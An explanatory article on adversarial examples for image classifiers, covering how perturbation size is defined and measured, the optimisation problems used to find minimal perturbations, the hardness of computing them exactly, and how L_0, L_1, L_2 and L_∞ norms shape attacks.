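# Adversarial examples as minimal perturbations, and how the size of a perturbation is measured

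## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. Typically, someone changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labels the object differently even though it is plainly the same. These errors matter for security, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) repeats the usual illustration of a subtly altered stop sign that an autonomous vehicle misreads as a speed limit. They also matter scientifically, because a classifier's labels can match a person's on thousands of ordinary pictures and then differ on an altered picture that looks identical to the original.

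Attacks on classifiers predate the term "adversarial example". Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to spam filters, which senders evaded by adding characters to their messages, and to a gradient-based attack by Biggio and colleagues on handwritten digits, where a person could easily tell the altered digits from the originals. Researchers in image recognition later looked for much smaller changes. This made the word "slightly" important, but it has no exact meaning until someone chooses how to measure the size of a change.

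### Images, scores and gradients

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Researchers usually write each pixel as a number from 0 to 1, so the picture becomes a vector x with 784 entries, or a point in 784-dimensional space. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel, so the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories such as frogs and trucks, have 3,072 entries each. The photographs in ImageNet, which classifiers commonly sort into 1,000 categories, have many more. Image files often store each number in 8 bits, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255 of the full range, about 0.004.

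The classifier turns this vector into one score for each label (ten for digits), and its answer f(x) is the label with the highest score. Points where two labels tie for the highest score form the decision boundary, and moving x across it changes the answer.

Training relies on a loss, J(x, y), a single number that is small when the correct label y scores well above the others and large when it does not. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal weights to bring the loss down over many labelled pictures. An attacker turns the procedure round, holding the weights fixed and varying the picture. The tool for this is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a vector g with one entry per pixel, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. For a small change δ to the picture,

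J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. The vector δ is the perturbation. An attacker who knows g knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken, and the same routine that computes gradients in training delivers g cheaply.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an attack that takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. A step of 0.007 changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In that network's units, 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

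### The 2013 experiments

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested an assumption that most people in computer vision would have accepted, that if a network recognises a picture, it should also recognise every picture very close to it, because a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. They took a correctly classified picture, picked a wrong label, and used an optimisation algorithm to search for the shortest perturbation that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

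"Intriguing properties of neural networks" includes adversarial examples for AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition had drawn the field to deep learning. AlexNet labelled the original pictures correctly but labelled the perturbed versions "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. Distortion here is the root mean square of the pixel changes, meaning the square root of the average squared change. On an 8-bit scale, 0.0065 is less than two steps out of 255. The paper magnifies the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. The examples were chosen at random, with no selection afterwards.

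The MNIST experiments are more informative because Szegedy and colleagues also tested the same classifiers with random noise. For each classifier, they measured the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training pictures to 0%. They then added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, and counted the errors. "Weight decay" in the table is a penalty on large weights during training.

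| Classifier | Error on unaltered training pictures | Adversarial distortion that gives 100% error | Error under Gaussian noise of 0.1 | Error under Gaussian noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, very heavy weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
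| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the two hidden-layer networks, a perturbation of about 0.06 is enough to make every answer wrong, but random noise of 0.1 causes no errors. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, makes the digits hardly readable, but accuracy is still 51%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

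The errors depend on a perturbation's direction as well as its size. A perturbation with a root mean square of 0.06 over 784 pixels has a straight-line length of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel is longer, about 2.8, but it is spread evenly over 784 independent directions, so its component along any one of them is typically only about 0.1. If the nearest part of the decision boundary is 1.7 away in a particular direction, the noise typically moves the image only about 0.1 toward it, while the adversarial perturbation covers the full distance.

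Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a linear classifier in d dimensions can withstand random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows as √d. They tested this on a linear classifier that separates 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest perturbation that changed the label had an average length of 0.08. Random noise could reach a length of 0.97 before more than 1% of the noisy copies changed label. The ratio is about 12, and their bounds for 784 pixels put it somewhere between 9 and 19. The nearest real image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average, so the classifier withstood random noise longer than that distance but failed under an adversarial perturbation about a ninth of it.

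Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d relation still holds when the decision boundary curves gently enough, and found that their estimates closely fitted deep networks. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied Gaussian noise, the kind used in 2013, and obtained the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights.

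A nearly flat boundary close to an input would be enough to explain why directed changes caused errors in the original experiment when random ones rarely did. Szegedy and colleagues suggested instead that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered densely among ordinary inputs as the rational numbers are among the reals, though they said they had no deep understanding of how common the pockets were. Under either explanation, sampling at random around a picture is a poor way to find or remove the errors near it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with random noise of plus or minus a fixed amount at every pixel, and it still failed on 86.2% of their adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the failure rate to 17.9%.

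The 2013 paper tested whether adversarial examples were an accident of one particular network by splitting the MNIST training pictures into two halves and training a network of the same design on each. Perturbations made for the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% in the second, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. Scaling the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, without changing their directions, raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size still gave only 2.7%. The two networks were vulnerable to perturbations in some of the same directions, even though they shared no training pictures.

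### The definition in three parts

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions. Let y be the correct label of x, D a measure of distance between pictures, and ε a threshold. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y, and f(x + δ) ≠ y, and D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

The threshold ε is called the budget. The minimal perturbation for a given picture is the smallest δ, measured by D, that produces an error on that picture.

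The condition f(x) = y excludes ordinary mistakes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) omits it and accepts that a perturbation of zero then counts as adversarial wherever the classifier is already wrong. Requiring f(x + δ) ≠ y excludes perturbations that leave the classification correct, including failed attacks. The distance condition prevents an attacker from replacing the image with an unrelated one. Without it, any photograph of a truck would count as an adversarial version of every correctly classified photograph of a frog, provided the classifier did not label the truck a frog.

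Some researchers do not require all three conditions. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no agreed definition. He prefers a much broader one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The change need not be small, there need not be an original picture, and the attack need not succeed. He does not require success because the error rate on adversarial examples would then always be 100%. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broad definition for security work. The narrow definition remains more common and, unlike the broad one, requires a measure of size.

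The definition also leaves out the correct label of the changed picture. It compares the new answer f(x + δ) only with y, the correct label of the *original*. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by this comparison. Some compare the new answer with the classifier's old answer, some with the true label of the original, and some with the true label of the changed input. All three agree if the classifier was right to begin with and if nearby inputs always share a true label, an assumption they call "truth proximity". This assumption can fail, for example when inputs are strings of zeros and ones and the true label is the first digit. Flipping that digit makes a perfect classifier change its answer, as it should. The first two kinds of definition count the new string as an adversarial example, one flip away from the original,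 but the third does not, because the new answer matches the new string's true label.

Diochnos and colleagues argue for the comparison with the changed input's true label, and later texts such as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) require that x and x + δ belong to the same true class. In principle this is clearly the better definition, but it is hard to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, the changed inputs usually have no labels. An experiment may generate thousands of perturbed pictures and show none of them to a person. Experimenters therefore use the three conditions instead and assume that a small ε leaves the true label unchanged.

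### Unnoticed changes and label-preserving changes

The distance condition therefore stands in for both "a person would not notice the change" and "the true label has not changed". Both hold in the ostrich pictures, so they are easy to confuse. If people decide the true label, the first implies the second, because someone who cannot tell two pictures apart has no grounds for labeling them differently. But a person can notice a change that leaves the true label the same, so the second does not imply the first.

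Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to viewers who have not paid, and who has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers can see the alteration but don't mind, because it is still the same match. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change content-preserving, and use "indistinguishable" only for changes that a person cannot detect even with the original to compare. This attacker does not need the change to be invisible, and a limit on visible change would exclude the attacks that happen in practice.

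An unnoticeable change can alter an input's true label only if human judgment doesn't define that label. A toy problem from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard comes close to such a case. Each picture contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and all the pixels in the vertical pictures are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort the pictures perfectly by adding up their brightness, and an invisible shift in brightness then flips its answer. The shifted picture is an adversarial example if the label means the direction of the line. But if the label means brightness, as it might for an instrument that sorts exposures, the shift also changes the true label, and the classifier's new answer is correct. This case is contrived, but Goodfellow makes the general point that human labels, though they may be the best approximation to the truth in object recognition,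 do not define it.

A small measured distance between two images does not guarantee that people will see the same digit in both. A member of Sharif and colleagues' team edited handwritten digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, until both a person and the classifier would read a different digit. The edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, and participants who saw the results named the original digit only 3% of the time. Other participants saw digits that an attack algorithm had altered to fool only the classifier. Those alterations changed slightly more of the pixels, 4.9%, but people still read 97% of the digits correctly.

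## The optimisation problems behind the definition

The three conditions let anyone check whether a given picture is an adversarial example, but they do not show how to find one. Researchers search for one by turning the conditions into an optimisation problem, in which they make one quantity as small or as large as possible while holding the others within limits. There are three common ways to set up the problem. Below, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation δ, by whatever measure the researcher has chosen, and m is the number of pixel values in the picture.

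In the minimum-norm problem, the error is a requirement and the search minimises size:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The last condition keeps all m pixel values between 0 and 1. The solution is the minimal perturbation. In the fixed-budget problem, size has a limit and the search makes the loss as high as it can:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

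The penalised problem has neither a limit on size nor a required error. It adds size and loss together, with a weight c on the size. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the problem is

minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The sum is low for a perturbation that is short and also brings the classifier close to answering t.

### The penalty method of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution of a minimum-norm problem by solving penalised problems. They measured the size of a perturbation by its straight-line length and required f(x + δ) = t. That requirement is difficult for a gradient-based algorithm to handle, because the label stays constant under most small changes and then jumps at the decision boundary. They replaced the requirement with the loss, which changes smoothly. They solved the penalised problem for different values of c with box-constrained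 L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based routine that keeps each variable within set limits.

A large c makes size expensive, so the solution stays close to x and keeps its old label. Lowering c lets the perturbation grow until the classifier answers t. The value to look for is therefore the largest c that still produces t. (The paper describes a search for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.)

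Szegedy and colleagues state without proof that this method is exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks. A function is convex if its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, as with a bowl. Let δ_c be the solution for a given c. No shorter perturbation can have as low a loss as δ_c, because its weighted sum would then be lower and δ_c would not be the solution. So δ_c is the shortest perturbation that reaches its level of loss, whether or not the loss is convex.

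Convexity guarantees that every level can be reached with some value of c. On a graph of the lowest loss attainable at each perturbation size, solving the penalised problem means raising a line of slope −c from below until it touches the graph. If the loss and the measure of size are both convex, the graph curves like a bowl, and some line touches it at every point. A network's graph can have bumps, and a line raised from below touches the graph on either side of a bump but never on top. As c falls, the solution jumps across the bump, and if the label changes somewhere on it, the method returns a longer perturbation than necessary. L-BFGS may also stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum, which cannot happen with a convex function.

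Even for convex losses, the argument works only if t wins exactly when the loss falls below some fixed level. This holds with two labels but can fail with three. Suppose a picture has two pixels, p and q, both 0, and the attacker wants label B. A linear classifier gives label A a score of 0.5, label B a score of p, and label C a score of p − q. Raising p just past 0.5 puts B ahead of A, and the slightest increase in q puts it ahead of C, so a perturbation barely longer than 0.5 is enough. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to B, where the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. This loss also falls as C drops further behind, so the penalised solution raises q more than necessary, and the perturbation is about 0.61 long by the time B wins.

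### Minimal size and robustness at a budget

A classifier is robust at ε on an input if it gives the correct label to every valid picture within the budget ε. This is true exactly when the minimal perturbation for that input is larger than ε. If the minimal perturbation is larger than ε, every perturbation within the budget is smaller than the smallest one that causes an error, so none of them causes an error. If it is no larger than ε, it lies within the budget and causes an error, so the classifier is not robust at ε.

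The size of an input's minimal perturbation therefore determines whether the model is robust on that input at each budget ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs whose minimal perturbation is larger than ε. If five inputs have minimal perturbations of size 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.1 and 40% at a budget of 0.4. Repeating the count for every ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

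Conversely, anyone who can decide whether an error exists within a given budget can find the minimal size by trying different budgets. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for a small network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using a program that either finds an error within the budget or proves that none exists. They measured size by the largest change to any one input value. For one test input, the minimal size lay between 0.025 and 0.05, and repeatedly halving that interval would determine the size to any precision.

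Solving the fixed-budget problem with the loss as its objective does not always show whether the classifier is robust, because a correctly classified picture can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose one picture within the budget gets a probability of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two wrong ones, while another gets 0.45 for the correct label and 0.55 for one wrong label. The first has the higher loss because its correct label has the lower probability, but only the second is misclassified. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses a different objective, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. This difference is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right, so the sign of its maximum within the budget shows whether the classifier is robust.

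### Targeted and untargeted problems

An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, which requires f(x + δ) = t. Biggio and Roli call these attacks error-generic and error-specific, because earlier security research had used "targeted" for attacks on a specific set of inputs or a given user.

Let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label t, and let d be the size of the untargeted minimum. Then d is the smallest of the d_t. Each targeted solution produces a wrong label, so d cannot be larger than any d_t. The untargeted solution produces some wrong label, so d cannot be smaller than the d_t for that label. An exact solver could therefore find the untargeted minimum by solving one targeted problem for each wrong label, which means nine problems for the ten digits and 999 for the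 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

The "ostrich" experiment was targeted, so its average distortion is the average distance the algorithm found to one chosen label. The nearest error of any kind is no further away and may well be closer. Targeted runs are useful even when any error will do. As Scionis and colleagues point out, aiming at a label can guide the search, and any misclassification it produces still counts.

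### Awkward inputs and the reference label

If the classifier already gets x wrong, the three conditions exclude x, but the minimum-norm problem still has a solution, δ = 0. In robust accuracy, such an input counts as an error at every budget, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0. If an average of minimal sizes includes these zeros, a classifier with many ordinary mistakes will have a low average even if changing its correct answers takes large perturbations. Anyone comparing averages therefore needs to know whether they include the zeros.

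The minimal perturbation need not be unique, and Szegedy and colleagues pick one solution arbitrarily. An input midway between two stretches of decision boundary has two nearest errors, in opposite directions. If size means the largest change to any pixel, and the classifier uses only one pixel, there are infinitely many solutions, because all the other pixels can change by up to the same amount without increasing the size. Every solution has the same minimal size, so the choice does not affect robust accuracy, but it may affect claims about what the minimal perturbation looks like.

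Sometimes no smallest perturbation exists. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) studies detectors that compute a score g(x) and flag the input as malicious unless g(x) is below 0. Suppose a detector for a single pixel has g(x) = x − 0.5, and the input is 0.8. Lowering the pixel by exactly 0.3 does not evade the detector, but lowering it by any larger amount does, so successful perturbations can be arbitrarily close to 0.3 and none is the smallest. The proof above assumed that a smallest perturbation exists, and its conclusion fails here at one budget, ε = 0.3, where the detector is robust although 0.3 is not larger than ε. If the pixel is stored in 8 bits, a smallest perturbation does exist, because the pixel can take only finitely many values. The input is 204/255, the first value below the threshold is 127/255,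 and the minimal perturbation is 77/255, or about 0.302.

The pixel range may also rule out a solution. If the score were g(x) = x + 0.1, the boundary would lie at −0.1, and no valid pixel could evade the detector. The minimal size is then usually defined as infinite. This agrees with the proof, since the detector is robust at every budget, but one infinite value makes an average infinite too.

The choice of reference label can make a much larger difference to the result. The minimum-norm problem above compares the new prediction with y, the true label of the original input. Biggio and Roli use the original prediction instead, requiring f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The two versions differ only when the classifier is wrong about x. In that case, the version with the original prediction gives the smallest change that produces a different prediction, which may be correct.

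Comparing the new answer with the true label of the *changed* input can give a very different distance, even for a classifier that is almost always right. Diochnos and colleagues show this with random strings of 100 bits. A string's true label is 1 if every bit on a certain list is 1, and otherwise 0. A learning algorithm tries to infer the list from 7,232 labelled strings. It starts with all 100 bits on its list and crosses off any bit that is 0 in a string labelled 1. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million has the label 1, so the algorithm almost never receives one and usually crosses nothing off. Its rule is still wrong on only about one string in a million.

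A random string contains about 50 zeros. An attacker has to flip all of them before the learned rule answers 1, so the nearest error is about 50 flips away if the reference is the original prediction or the original true label. But flipping only the ten or so zeros among the 20 bits on the true list changes the true label to 1, while the learned rule still answers 0. The nearest error is therefore about 10 flips away if the reference is the changed string's true label. The classifier keeps the same answer when it should change it, and a search for f(x + δ) ≠ y cannot find errors of that kind.

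### Whether an adversarial example has to be minimal

The three conditions do not require an adversarial example to be minimal. Any perturbation within the budget that causes an error qualifies, even if it is much larger than necessary, and researchers have trained classifiers on such perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation because they were studying the network. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see which features of a picture the network had learned to rely on. The group expected that changing the network's classification would require visible changes to the object or the background.

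Measuring a model by minimal perturbation size avoids having to choose ε. The choice matters because one model's robust accuracy may start higher than another's but fall faster as ε grows, so their ranking can reverse. Scionis and colleagues compared rankings of defended models at different values of ε. When they measured size as straight-line length, moving away from the value used in a popular benchmark shifted 17 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places. When they measured it as the largest change to any pixel, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

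Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can easily stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary, by moving the threshold a little. In the one-pixel example, the minimal perturbation leaves the pixel at 127/255, about 0.498, and a defender who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.49 catches it. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 would do better to lower the pixel to 0.3. In their formulation, the attacker therefore minimises the score g(x) within a maximum distance, which is a fixed-budget problem. The distance represents the attacker's effort, or how much can change before the attack loses its purpose. For example, a spammer can replace only so many words before the message stops making sense.

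The attacker may also lack a copy of the detector and have to train a substitute on similar data. The real detector can easily still catch a sample that is just past the substitute's boundary. The 2013 experiment with two networks supports this, since perturbations made for one network fooled the other far more often once Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them. Biggio and colleagues also suggest adding a term to the objective that favours samples resembling known legitimate ones, because the detector's score is unreliable in regions with little training data. The attacker may then need more changes to reach the same score, but has a better chance of evading the detector.

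Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They accept minimal perturbations for studying a model's sensitivity, but want security tests to use the inputs that the model misclassifies most confidently within a limit on perturbation size, and to be repeated as that limit is raised. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot's vision system recognises 28 kinds of object, and a defence rejects inputs that are too far from the training data in a network's internal features. The defence worked only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the internal features of an altered picture became indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker wanted the system to report, although the picture still looked nothing like that object. Testing the defence only with the smallest perturbations that fool the undefended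 classifier would have missed this failure.

Biggio and Roli also argue that minimal perturbations give guarantees only against an average level of change, not against the worst case. This is true of the average minimal size, but the individual sizes determine robust accuracy at every budget, as proved above. Biggio and Roli themselves co-wrote *Adversarial Frontiers* with others, and it builds its robustness curves from minimum-norm attacks. Minimal sizes are enough to count the inputs on which an attacker who knows the classifier can succeed. They do not show how far past the boundary the attacker can get, which matters if the threshold may move or the attacker has only a substitute classifier.

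### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Szegedy and colleagues described finding the exact minimum as hard in general. Katz and colleagues made a related claim precise for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Each ReLU is in one of these two states. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network's scores become linear functions of the pixels. If size is also measured by something like the largest change to any pixel, finding the smallest perturbation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the states depend on the input, and n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

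Katz and colleagues set out to prove that no method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. They asked whether, given a ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, any allowed input produces an allowed output. They argued that this question is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast way of finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

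Their proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

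which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof has to exclude these intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a flaw in this step in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, s − x) + max(0, x − 1 + s), where s is a very small number, and required its value to lie between 0 and s. At x = 1/2 the value is 0, which the requirement allows. Setting every input to 1/2 then gives every clause a value of 1, even if no assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Requiring the value to be exactly s leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

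Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a solution can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing the state of each ReLU and using a linear program to find the input. With both repairs, the result holds, and the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

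The theorem concerns general limits on inputs and outputs, but a small change to the construction extends it to minimal perturbations. Suppose a classifier adds up all the clause values and all the extra expressions, and answers "yes" only if the total reaches its upper bound, which is the number of clauses plus s times the number of variables. A picture with every pixel at 1/2 gets "no". If some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses, the corresponding picture of 0s and 1s gets "yes", and the minimal perturbation changes every pixel by 1/2. If no such choice exists, no valid picture gets "yes" and there is no solution. An algorithm that always found the exact minimum, or correctly reported that there was none, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

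NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be easier. Katz and colleagues' program considers the two states of a ReLU separately only when it has to, and handled aircraft networks of 300 ReLUs. The time still rose steeply with the perturbation budget. For one input, the program took 6 seconds to prove there was no error within 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for 0.1. Image classifiers are usually far larger, so researchers mostly rely on attacks that find small adversarial perturbations without proving that no smaller one exists. The sizes they report are upper bounds on the true minimum, so robust accuracy calculated from them may be too high.

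## The L_p norms and what each one counts

The optimisation problems above leave the measure of size, ‖δ‖, open. Most research on adversarial examples uses one of four measures, called L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_∞. For a perturbation with n entries, the general formula is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

The L_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to every entry. The L_2 norm is the straight-line length used in the 2013 experiments. Because it squares each change, one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit, L_∞, is the largest absolute change to any entry. L_0 is the number of entries that change.

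Here are three perturbations of a picture with four grey pixels:

| Perturbation | L_0 | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three have the same L_2 size. By L_0 and L_1 the first is the smallest, and by L_∞ it is the largest.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists L_0 among the L_p norms, as many researchers do, but L_0 is not a norm. The formula has no value at p = 0, because the exponent 1/p would mean dividing by zero. A norm also has to scale with the vector, so that halving every entry halves the size. Halving (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) gives (0.15, −0.2, 0, 0), which is half as large by L_1, L_2 and L_∞, but its L_0 is still 2. L_0 meets the other requirements, since it is zero only when nothing changes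 and the size of a sum of two perturbations is never more than the sum of their sizes. It is therefore a valid distance between pictures. But scaling down a perturbation will not bring it within an L_0 budget, and an L_0 budget does not limit how far each chosen pixel moves within the range from black to white.

### The nearest error of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the minimal perturbation exactly and shows what kind of change each norm favours. Suppose the classifier has two labels and chooses between them by the sign of w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. To reach the decision boundary, a perturbation has to cancel the score, so w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do. For any p and q of at least 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

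|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

The left side has to equal |w·x + b|, so

‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The quantity ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of w. L_2 is its own dual, and L_1 and L_∞ are duals of each other. For L_∞, the inequality holds because w·δ is the sum of each weight times its change, and no change is larger than ‖δ‖_∞. The sum therefore cannot exceed ‖δ‖_∞ times ‖w‖_1, the sum of the absolute weights. Swapping w and δ in this argument gives the L_1 case.

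Some perturbation always attains this bound, so it is the exact distance to the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the solution for L_2, where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and a formula for other norms. The formula changes each pixel in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1), in whichever direction moves the score toward zero. For L_2 the exponent is 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights. For L_∞ the exponent is 0, so every pixel with a nonzero weight changes by the same amount. The formula breaks down for L_1, where q is infinite. But one unit of change to pixel i moves the score by |w_i|, so the smallest L_1 perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest |w_i|.

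Take w = (3, 4) and w·x + b = 6.

| Measure of size | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Minimal δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | (−0.857, −0.857) |
| L_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 6/5 = 1.2 | (−0.72, −0.96) |
| L_1 | 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 | (0, −1.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the score by 6. The L_2 perturbation, for example, lowers it by 3 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.96 = 6. A slightly larger step in the same direction crosses the boundary.

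The example ignores the pixel range, which would rule out a change of 1.5. Within that range, an attacker minimizing L_1 changes the pixel with the largest weight as far as possible, then moves on to the pixel with the next largest weight. The range matters even more for L_0, because without it changing one pixel would always be enough. To find the smallest L_0 solution, an attacker ranks the pixels by how far each could move the score if pushed to the end of its range, then pushes them there in that order until the label changes.

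With more than two labels, the same calculation is repeated for each wrong label, using the difference between its weights and the current label's. The nearest wrong label gives the minimal perturbation, and which label is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose label B's score is 5 below the current label's, with a weight difference of (5, 0), and label C's is 6 below, with a weight difference of (3, 4). The distance to B is 1 in all three norms. The distance to C is 0.857 in L_∞, 1.2 in L_2 and 1.5 in L_1. The minimal perturbation therefore changes the label to C under L_∞ and to B under L_2 and L_1.

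### Whether L_1 attacks need concentrated changes

For small steps in a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w. Tramèr and Boneh explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that the most effective small step changes every pixel by the same magnitude under L_∞, follows the gradient under L_2, and changes a single pixel under L_1. But the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the linear result does not show whether a successful L_1 perturbation has to concentrate on a few pixels.

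Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by capping the change to any one colour value while keeping the L_1 budget fixed. They ran three L_1 attacks on each of six classifiers trained without any defence, tightening the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate at some cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest such cap for each combination, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, and the typical largest change fell by a median of 80%.

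Shirian and colleagues measured how widely a perturbation spreads by its "effective support", ‖δ‖_1² / ‖δ‖_2². This equals k when k entries change by equal amounts and the rest stay fixed. For the three perturbations of four pixels above, it is 1, 1.96 and 4. Effective support nearly tripled under the selected caps. The change was much larger for one attack on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, where a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89% to 85%. The researchers also reran the uncapped attack on each picture at the same L_1 size as the capped attack. The uncapped perturbations had a median largest change of 0.457 and an effective support of 215 colour values, compared with 0.016 and 1,770 for the capped ones.

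These results are compatible with the linear calculation. An L_1 budget is usually larger than the minimal perturbation for most pictures, so the attacker can use the surplus to make a less efficient, more spread-out change. As this explanation predicts, doubling the budget either left the selected cap the same or allowed a tighter one in all 18 combinations. The experiment therefore shows that concentrating the change is mostly unnecessary at the budgets tested, but not that the smallest L_1 perturbations are spread out.

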